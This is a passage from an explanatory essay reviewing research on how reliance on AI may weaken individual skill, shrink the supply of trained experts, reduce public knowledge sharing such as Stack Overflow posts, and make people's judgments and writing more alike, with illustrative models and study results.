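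*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some of them had an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering incorrectly.

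| Experiment | Solved without AI: had used AI / had not | Skipped: had used AI / had not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems. Weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying answers, but those without it could not, so the comparison was unfair to the AI group. The second experiment used a test given before the assistant appeared, and the gap in success shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment, but it was in the other two.

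The people without AI probably did better because they had just practised on eleven or twelve problems, while many of those with AI had practised on far fewer. Ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot is too short a time to destroy anyone's knowledge of fractions. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had no assistant. As in the programming study, people had chosen for themselves how to use the AI. The AI group also skipped more problems, which suggests that they were less motivated, perhaps because working out an answer is tedious after getting instant ones. Liu and colleagues tested everyone straight away, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

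Other work suggests some of these effects can last longer. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework remembered less on a later test. They also cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it. A version of the assistant designed to work more like a tutor partly avoided this harm.

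*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ordinary students are learning less, using ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The data included 3.2 million records of students working on problems and results from placement tests, some of them supervised. After ChatGPT was released, students began to finish faster on the kinds of problem they could easily hand to a chatbot. This change grew over nearly three years and disappeared when students were supervised.

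According to AccuTrain's *AI Is Eroding Math Skills with Faster Solutions and Lower Test Scores*, the share of word problems that students answered correctly fell to about 60 per cent. The odds of a correct answer dropped by roughly a quarter, which implies that the share was about two-thirds before the decline. Performance on graphing problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, did not fall. This is evidence against some explanations other than AI use, such as disruption from the pandemic, which should have affected graphing as well. The researchers couldn't see which students were using AI, and the work has not been peer reviewed. But it covers years of normal study, unlike the short experiments.

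Schools that rely on homework marks could miss a decline in learning. A study of more than 26,000 Chinese secondary students linked AI use to an 18 per cent rise in homework scores and a 20 per cent fall in exam results (Rogelberg, 2026, *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*). Homework marks used to be a reasonable proxy for learning because students had to do the thinking to earn them. This link doesn't prove that AI caused the fall in exam results, since students who were already struggling may have used it more.

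Newcomers may be more affected than people who learned before AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people practise, found that later cohorts practised differently, in a way consistent with using AI. It also found that the shift did not come from established users adopting AI. The study could not establish that AI caused the difference.

AI can also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors who had trained with or without an AI detector and reported that AI-assisted training improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. Six doctors are too few to settle much, but a detector that marks a growth the trainee has missed gives immediate feedback, while the trainee still has to steer the camera and judge what is there. A chatbot that gives a finished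 answer leaves the learner nothing to do. FutureEd, an education policy organization, notes that carefully designed AI tutors have raised achievement in controlled experiments by asking questions and withholding answers until students have reasoned for themselves. Whether AI builds or weakens skill therefore depends heavily on which of these designs people choose, and a student with a deadline has an obvious reason to choose the one that gives the answer.

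### The supply of experts

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can do it but would struggle to write it down. A junior lawyer learns which contract clauses will cause trouble partly by drafting dull contracts and having a senior lawyer correct them. If AI drafts the contracts, the firm saves a junior's salary but no longer trains juniors this way, and even an excellent tutor can't help people who never enter the profession.

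The economist Enrique Ide modelled this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). In his model, young workers pick up tacit knowledge by doing entry-level tasks alongside experienced people, and later pass it on. Automating those tasks raises output immediately but leaves the next generation less skilled, which slows growth in the long run. Ide shows that a competitive market automates more entry-level work than is best for society. An employer might automate too much because it gets the savings this year, while much of the harm falls on future employers and on trainees who haven't been born yet.

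Ide's rough calculations suggest that automating entry-level work with AI could lower the long-run growth of American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. At the upper figure, output per person after thirty years would be about a tenth lower than it would otherwise have been. These estimates depend on how much entry-level work AI takes over and how much people learn from doing that work, and neither is well known. He also finds that AI assistants can partly compensate by helping people who missed out on early training, although the same help may weaken young workers' reasons to learn.

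There is some evidence that employers are already hiring fewer young people. In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

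Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and many can be done from home. Beginners learn less when they work apart from experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline remained when they excluded occupations suited to remote work, so remote work probably explains only part of it, if any. Higher interest rates and a correction after the technology industry's hiring boom could also have contributed.

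A profession that hires too few beginners will run short of experts, whatever the reason for the low hiring. However, employment figures are a poor guide to the supply of experts because they combine jobs that rarely lead to senior specialist roles, such as customer service, with jobs such as programming, where most senior people began as juniors.

### Why a shortage arrives late

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts whose careers last 30 years, with equal numbers at every stage. About 33 retire each year and 33 newcomers replace them. Now suppose employers hire half as many newcomers. These numbers are not calibrated to a real profession.

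The profession steadily loses about 17 experts a year. It has 833 after ten years and 500 after thirty, when the last members of the larger generations have retired. Average experience, a common sign of quality, rises from 15 years to 17 over the first decade because there are fewer beginners. A manager might take that as evidence that the workforce was in better shape than ever.

The example also treats newcomers as experts on the day they start. If training takes eight years, the number of experts won't fall for the first eight years after employers cut the number of trainees, because everyone already in training will still qualify.

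Repair is even slower. If employers restore the full intake after ten years, the profession stays at 833 for the next twenty years, because the large older generations are still retiring at 33 a year and the newcomers only replace them. It starts to recover when the half-sized generations reach retirement, and returns to 1,000 forty years after the original cut. To recover sooner, it would have to train more people each year than it ever did before.

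The decline is gradual, with a long delay and no tipping point, and restoring the intake of trainees eventually restores the number of experts. A smaller profession may also be what society needs if AI has really taken over half the work.

### Where a tipping point could arise

One person's unaided skill probably declines smoothly too. Liu and colleagues propose a loop in which each task that AI finishes in seconds makes working by hand feel slower, so the next task is more tempting to hand over. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a similar loop among the accountants. But as in the radiology example, such a loop creates a tipping point only if it is strong enough, and nobody has measured its strength for any real skill. The Norwegian doctors showed no sign of being stuck at a lower level after their tool was gone, although they had used it for a limited time. Even if some individuals did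 pass a tipping point, they would do so at different times, so the average across a profession would still fall gradually.

A stronger loop is possible in a profession because experts train their own replacements. In the earlier example of 1,000 experts, suppose that ordinary work, such as treating patients, takes up 600 of them full-time. The other 400 can teach, and every ten of them can train one new expert a year. The profession can therefore train up to 40 people a year and needs only 33. These numbers are again illustrative.

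Employers halve the intake as before. After four years, 933 experts remain, and the 333 who are free to teach can train just enough people to replace those who retire. If employers wait any longer to restore the intake, the number of experts will keep falling, even with every training place open and plenty of people wanting to enter. After ten years, for example, 833 experts remain, and the 233 who are free to teach can train only 23 people a year, while 33 retire. Each loss leaves fewer teachers, and after about twelve more years all 600 remaining experts are busy with ordinary work and none can teach.

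As with the fishery, the danger comes from a demand that doesn't fall as the stock shrinks. AI could also remove the danger by reducing that demand. If the ordinary work needed 400 experts instead of 600, the profession would have 433 people free to teach after ten years and could train 43 a year, more than enough to recover. But hospitals or firms would have to spend the saved time on teaching, when they could use it to produce more of whatever they are measured on.

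A real profession could also recruit from abroad, bring back retired members, pay experts to teach instead of doing other work, or use simulators and AI tutors for part of the training. These options are weakest in small specialties where learners need close supervision on real cases and every country is short of the same experts. Training programmes may also close when they have too few students to cover their costs, and the remaining experts would then have to rebuild them before they could teach anyone. Clarke predicted that societies would close medical and law schools, which would have the same effect.

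No study has shown that AI has pushed any profession past such a point. Professional bodies could look for the risk now, because they can count most of what matters: how many trainees qualify each year, how many experts are about to retire, and how many hours the remaining experts have free to teach. They are least likely to record the teaching hours, which are what run out in the example.

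## Shared knowledge: when AI advice removes the reason to learn

Experts also draw on knowledge that none of them could have produced alone. When a programmer tracks down an unusual fault and posts the solution online, strangers can use it for years. AI could deplete this shared knowledge even while giving everyone good advice, because people who get an answer from AI have less reason to work the problem out themselves, and so have less new knowledge to share.

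Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this concern mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In the model's worst outcome, which they call knowledge collapse, shared general knowledge falls to zero because people have stopped learning. Peterson had used the phrase in 2024 to mean a narrowing of knowledge towards common views.

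### Two kinds of knowledge from the same effort

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which is useful to everybody, and knowledge of one's own case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is happening in a particular patient. The model treats each decision as two guesses, one about the general state of the world and one about the case. A correct guess about the case is worth nothing unless the general guess is also correct, though a correct general guess may be worth something by itself.

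The same effort improves both people's knowledge of their own case and general knowledge. But each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions, so people decide how hard to study based only on what they will learn about their own case. They ignore the benefit to everyone else, which economists call an externality, so they learn less than would be best for society, even without AI.

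AI advice in the basic model concerns only the person's own case, and it reduces effort because it leaves less to find out. General knowledge increases effort because it makes study more useful. Suppose an hour's study makes a doctor 10 percentage points more likely to understand a patient's case. If her general knowledge is right 80 per cent of the time, the hour raises her chance of getting both right by 8 points. If it is right only 20 per cent of the time, the hour adds 2 points. When general knowledge declines, people therefore have less reason to study, and they contribute less to it.

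### How the stock is renewed

The stock changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λIe) + Σ²

- X(t) is the stock of general knowledge in period t. The model measures it as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors, so a higher X means more accurate guesses.
- e is the effort each person makes.
- I is the number of people who pool what they learn.
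- λ is the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort produces, so λIe is everything people add in one period.
- Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. New diseases and new software make old knowledge a worse guide.

Suppose that Σ² is 0.1 and the stock is 5, which are illustrative values not calibrated to any real field. If people add 5 in a period, precision rises to 10 and the error variance drops to 0.1. Change in the world then adds 0.1 to the variance, bringing it to 0.2 and precision back to 5. If people add only 2.5 each period, the stock declines towards 3.9. If they add nothing, it falls to 3.3 after one period, 2.5 after two and 0.8 after ten.

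The model leaves out forgetting, so the stock of shared knowledge falls only because the world changes. If Σ², which measures that change, were zero, the stock could never fall. In this model, mathematics would therefore lose much less than programming, because old proofs stay valid, but the model doesn't consider whether anybody could still follow them.

### When the decline feeds itself

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. At an elasticity of 4, a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4 per cent, and a 10 per cent fall reduces it by about a third. In the model, effort e has a cost of e^α/α, where α is greater than 1, so the elasticity is 1/(α − 1).

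The model has a threshold at an elasticity of 4. Suppose the stock is already small and falls to a quarter of its level. The reward for learning then halves, and the effort needed to keep the stock steady falls to a sixteenth because there is less knowledge to go out of date. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward also cuts actual effort to a sixteenth, so both fall by the same proportion. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to an eighth, which is more than is needed to keep the stock steady, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second and the stock keeps shrinking.

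Below 4, then, any society with some general knowledge ends up at the same stable level. More accurate AI lowers that level, which approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit but never reaches zero.

Above 4, zero is also a stable state. If a high stable state exists as well, a breakpoint lies between the two, as in the fishery model. More accurate AI lowers the high state and raises the breakpoint until they meet at a critical accuracy. Above that accuracy, zero is the only stable state. A slight improvement in AI could therefore change the long-run stock from substantial to nothing. The decline would take many periods, and a period has no set length in the model.

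Such a society could collapse without AI if its stock were low enough. AI increases the danger by raising the breakpoint. The figure of 4 also depends on the assumption that contributions to general knowledge fall in proportion to effort. The threshold would be 2 if a 1 per cent cut in effort reduced contributions by 2 per cent, and 8 if it reduced them by half a per cent.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

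Better advice always helps the person who receives it, given the general knowledge available at the time. The harm falls on later generations, who inherit less of that knowledge. The percentages below are illustrative and don't come from the model.

| Situation | General guess right | Own-case guess right | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Fairly accurate AI, at first | 80% | 80% | 64% |
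| Fairly accurate AI, in the long run | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Very accurate AI, in the long run | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |

The table leaves out the effort that people save by using AI. Acemoglu and colleagues include it and still find that welfare eventually falls as AI advice becomes more accurate. Once the advice is good, making it more accurate adds little, but each additional loss of general knowledge does more damage because less of it is left. In some versions of their model, the best accuracy is zero because any AI advice lowers welfare in the long run.

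Better pooling has no such drawback. If more people share what they learn, for example through professional networks or public archives, the same effort adds more to the common stock, and the richer stock gives everyone more reason to learn. Better pooling also lowers the breakpoint and raises the critical accuracy, but this protection grows slowly. Once the pool is very large, doubling the critical accuracy requires roughly squaring the number of people in it, for instance from a thousand to a million.

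Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a policy of withholding AI advice until the stock of knowledge recovers, then permanently capping the accuracy of the advice. With a very large pool, the best cap approaches 1/α of the critical accuracy. Collapse is a stable outcome only if α is below 1.25, so wherever a cap is needed, the best cap is more than 80 per cent of the critical accuracy. A regulator who set the cap 25 per cent above the best level would therefore cause the collapse.

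In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that international limits on accuracy would be very hard to agree on and verify. They favour better pooling, which seems right to me because nobody knows what the critical accuracy is.

### How much depends on the assumptions

General knowledge collapses completely only if knowledge of one's own case is worthless without it. That assumption is too strong for much real advice, since a patient who knows no medicine can still benefit from hearing which of two pills to take. If knowledge of one's own case had even a little value by itself, people would keep making some effort to learn however small the stock of general knowledge became, so the stock would settle at a low level instead of vanishing.

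The patient would still need correct advice, and an AI system may itself depend on an up-to-date public record to provide it. The basic model omits this danger because it holds AI accuracy fixed while the stock of shared knowledge shrinks. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models a related loop, in which AI systems get worse as they train on the output of earlier systems. In that model too, each person's sensible decision to use AI can leave everybody worse off.

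The model also assumes that people get no noticeable benefit from their own general learning. But a doctor who studies a disease for one patient can use what she learned for the next, so she might have more reason to study if public information became unreliable. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could learn from AI and found a version of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying brings a population no lasting benefit because copiers discover nothing new. The paradox disappeared when people learned for themselves after a copied answer failed, but that remedy works only where people can recognize the failure.

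Everyone in the model is also identical and makes decisions for only one period, so it has no older experts who maintain knowledge for others. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins compares this omission to leaving grandmothers out of human evolution. She draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argued that women past childbearing age helped children survive. Senior doctors and engineers may similarly maintain knowledge for the sake of their apprentices or reputations, even when AI has removed the reason to study their own cases.

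A steady contribution from such people would remove the zero state. In the earlier illustration, people added 5 each period to keep the stock at 5. If experts supplied a tenth of that amount whatever the incentives, the stock would settle at 2 or higher even if everybody else stopped learning. I think Robbins is right about the endpoint, but experts start as beginners, and if AI takes over the work that trains beginners, this contribution could also dwindle after a few decades.

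Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar result for synthetic data, which AI generates without fresh human learning. Examples come from games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the results. If a fixed amount of this data enters the stock each period, the stock never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it.

This extension varies the accuracy of advice while holding the amount of synthetic data constant. In practice, better AI might improve both, so the stock could grow. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They also suggest that AI could help people turn private solutions into public documents. Acemoglu and colleagues examine an AI that gets better at pooling human knowledge as its advice improves. They find that the stock still approaches zero unless pooling grows exponentially at a fast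 enough rate.

No one has measured the elasticity. Acemoglu and colleagues offer no estimate, and Kallel and El Louadi call it the most important target for future research. They propose studying teams that receive AI tools at different times and tracking how much each team contributes in public. But they define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to the reward for learning. A steep fall in contributions after AI arrives wouldn't by itself show that a field's elasticity was above 4, because AI might have removed most of the reward.

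The elasticity probably differs between fields. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) suggests that AI is less likely to displace learning in professions with mandatory training. A medical student has to pass the same examinations however good the AI is, whereas an amateur programmer can stop studying at any time.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after ChatGPT

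The best evidence that people share less knowledge when AI can answer their questions comes from programming. Programmers ask and answer questions publicly on Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to replace. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

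Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, the fall averaged 15 per cent over those months and reached about 25 per cent by the end. Questions alone fell by an average of 10 per cent, so answers must have fallen by more, though the result for questions was only marginally significant. The true effect could be larger, because some users of the comparison sites were probably turning to ChatGPT too.

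*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different method and found a fall of about 20 per cent within 15 weeks. The two teams disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch's team found a sharp fall among new users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls among people who had posted before.

The decline has continued. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend. This estimate is less secure than the six-month figures because it uses no comparison sites and projects a two-year trend three years ahead. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026),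 the site received 17,938 questions in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026. The July 2026 figure is 99 per cent below the peak of March 2014, but AI can't explain the whole fall, since the peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT.

The evidence from Wikipedia is much weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of popular, recently created articles. They compared the articles it could imitate well with those it could not, for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. During their first six months, the articles GPT-3.5 could imitate lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance.

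These losses are relative. Activity on the easily imitated articles hardly changed, and the gap opened mostly because activity on the others rose. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared editions in different languages and found no clear link between access to ChatGPT and changes in editing. In most of the languages with a significant change in edits, speakers had no official access to ChatGPT. Editors may respond more slowly than readers, but neither study shows that ChatGPT has reduced contributions to Wikipedia.

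### Whether fewer posts mean less knowledge

New posts add to Stack Overflow's stock of answers, which would remain even if nobody asked another question. Those answers lose value only as software changes, but software changes quickly.

Many of the missing questions might also have added little. Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* Han and colleagues found that the share of advanced questions about Python, a programming language, rose from 15 per cent to more than half over three years, while the share of basic questions fell from about a third to about 7 per cent.

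But the number of advanced questions can fall even when their share rises. If the 80 per cent decline across all 30 languages also applied to Python, then only 20 questions were asked for every 100 that the old trend predicted. About 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with 15 in every 100 before, so by this rough calculation the number of advanced questions fell by more than a quarter. Votes from other users also suggest that the site lost good posts. If ChatGPT had replaced only the poor ones, the share of badly rated posts should have fallen, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in how users rated posts. Even the loss of easy questions could matter later, since beginners often start taking part by asking or answering them.

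Programmers may also be solving the same problems in private, in conversations with AI or on their companies' internal sites. Kallel and El Louadi argue that counts from a single website can't show whether knowledge has been lost or has moved elsewhere. *Coding Alone?* found that on GitHub, where programmers develop software together, individuals' output had become less closely linked to how much they took part in public discussion and review. The paper leaves open whether they were exchanging ideas elsewhere. An AI company might learn from its users' private conversations and pass on the solutions through its product, but the public couldn't read or correct them, and rival companies couldn't build on them.

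A more direct test would start with faults in recently released software that experts have already solved. Each year, researchers could check what share of the solutions a person can find in public sources without using AI. If that share fell, the public record would be falling behind, however many posts it contained. The researchers could then give AI systems the same faults to see whether the systems could supply the missing solutions or whether each programmer had to work them out again.

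## Epistemic diversity: many people relying on the same models

Epistemic diversity protects a society because independent errors tend to cancel when people pool their judgements, and because minority approaches are available when the dominant one fails. If people take their answers from the same few AI models, they may all make the same mistakes, so a society could lose this reserve even while its members keep learning.

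Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment, and each tries a different method with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Now suppose an AI model recommends the same method to all of them, with a 30 per cent chance of success. Each laboratory triples its own chance by switching. But if the method works for all ten or for none, the chance that anybody finds a treatment falls to 30 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next example.

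### How shared errors shrink a crowd

If 1,000 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10, their average will typically be wrong by only about 0.3, provided their errors are independent. If they share part of their error, that part doesn't cancel. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the crowd's:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

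N is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of N people's errors has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, while the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula for the effective number.

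A thousand people count as about 91 independent judges when the correlation between their judgments, ρ, is 0.01, about 10 when it is 0.1, and 2 when it is 0.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges, points out that the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ. A million people with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore still count as two.

Most of the loss therefore comes early. The effective number declines smoothly and recovers if the correlation falls again. People already share errors because they read the same textbooks and newspapers, so real crowds probably lost most of their effective number long before AI. But they can still lose accuracy. If individual errors stay the same size, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubles the typical error of the crowd's average.

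A crowd's combined estimate can also become less accurate even as each member's estimate improves. Suppose everyone in the example blends their own estimate with one from the same AI model, and the model's typical error is also 10 and unrelated to their own errors.

| Weight each person gives the AI | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average |
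| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.012 | 76 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 10 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 7.1 | 5.0 |

An employer who tracked individual accuracy would see only improvement. If the AI's own typical error were below 0.3, the average would improve too. The danger is greatest on questions where AI is at least about as good as one person but worse than many independent people together.

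Independent errors are useful even when decisions aren't averaged. If ten employers each mistakenly reject a fifth of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, almost no good applicant will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model, all ten could reject the same fifth. Researchers call this reliance on one underlying model an algorithmic monoculture, and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that it can produce correlated errors and decisions. A monoculture also makes everyone dependent on one supplier. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that if a few models distribute most knowledge, the institutions that run them gain much of the power newspapers and broadcasters once had over which issues people consider important.

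### Why different models give similar answers

Consulting models from several companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one implies or contradicts the other. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.44. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers that the answer key rejects. The result applies only to those models and questions.

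One reason for the similarity is that language models learn from much of the same text and tend to reproduce what is common in it. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) repeatedly asked two small models for lists of languages. Italian appeared 508 times in the answers and a sign language once, although by his figures slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. The comparison is a little unfair, since there are many sign languages and each has far fewer users than Italian, but it shows that a whole category can almost disappear from a model's answers.

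In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested similarity on a larger scale, collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They turned every answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. On a scale where 1 means the same embedding, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

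But people might also give similar answers to these requests, and Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers for comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that answers to the same request can look similar even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

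Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Human writers often compare time to a river too, and nobody yet knows how much more varied metaphors from 750 people would have been.

Models could become more alike as their output enters later models' training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses some minority view. A random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample without the view would have no example of it, and neither would a successor trained only on that model's output. Peterson describes this loss of rare material as the early stage of model collapse. He cites evidence that adding original human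 data can prevent it under some conditions. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) presents a model in which accuracy declines faster when original data makes up a smaller share of what AI systems learn from.

AI output can also feed back into AI systems without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated AI systems that look up documents before they answer, and found that answers narrowed when the systems had written those documents themselves. People can also pass on AI output in their own writing. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about them by hand, an AI-text detector would find nothing, even though the model chose the films.

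### What people write with AI's help

Similar suggestions matter less if people develop them in different ways. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested this with 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence story. They were randomly assigned to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI help.

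The evaluators rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how publishable the stories seemed. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories in both AI groups were more alike. Similarity to the rest of the group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and by 0.72 points with five, which Doshi and Hauser describe as 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the range of scores among unaided stories.

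The experiment gives good evidence that AI caused the similarity, because it assigned access to AI at random. However, the increase was small and came from one model that is now old. The writers also wrote very short stories for a study and had no reason to stand out from one another. A novelist competing for readers might reject an idea that a model could give to everyone.

### The range of scientific topics

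Scientists do have to stand out, since journals want new results. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for narrowing in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they measured how much pairs of papers differed in their words and technical terms. The average difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, well before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on topics such as deep learning.

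Much of the similarity among papers in the health and life sciences came from standard statements about matters such as licensing and author contributions. The papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, as one would expect if language models were narrowing research, but removing 105 of these stock phrases from the comparison of technical terms made the trend much flatter.

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than papers that didn't. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. The study measured range as the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to the most distant one, so a single unusual paper can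 determine the result. A second measure, which used the whole distribution, also showed more concentration among the AI papers.

The two studies are compatible. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of those that Hao and colleagues examined, so they could be narrow without making science as a whole noticeably narrower. Most of the AI papers used older methods than language models. AI is also easiest to use where data are plentiful, so it may have attracted scientists already working on data-rich topics. Still, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and if more scientists follow them, the effect on science as a whole could grow.

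Other studies disagree about what has happened since 2022. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists had moved into more fields and worked with people from more varied backgrounds. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers and concluded that language models at first widened the range of medical research but eventually narrowed it. Both could be right, because individuals can broaden their work while the group becomes more alike. For example, if every biologist takes up machine learning, each works in more fields than before but has more in common with the others.

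The effect could be larger if AI chooses the research questions. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from. But the study compares untested ideas with finished papers, and researchers often move far from their first idea after an unexpected experimental result.

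### Peterson's model of narrowing

Peterson models how cheap AI answers could narrow what a whole society believes. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the full range of knowledge, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre of that range. The 100 most recent samples form public belief. People earn more if their sample brings public belief closer to the truth, so neglected ideas become more valuable. People gradually learn which kind of sample pays better.

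Peterson measures the gap between public belief and the truth on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. When AI samples cost the same as full ones, the gap is 0.09. A 20 per cent discount on AI raises it to 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times as far from the truth. A 50 per cent discount raises it to 0.40, which he reports as 3.2 times as far, although 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

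The damage is smaller when people learn faster which samples are more valuable, but turnover between generations increases it. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the ideas it inherits are the full range and searches only among them. Without this turnover, public belief loses the ideas at its edges but doesn't keep narrowing. The decline continues only when people no longer know what is missing. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people lose the incentive to learn, whereas here they may keep learning from an ever smaller range.

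None of the numbers in Peterson's model come from real data, and the result depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. If the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the centre, the effect is minimal. Real models can often explain an obscure theory to someone who asks about it by name, so the more realistic danger is that fewer people will know such theories exist.

### One global system or several local ones

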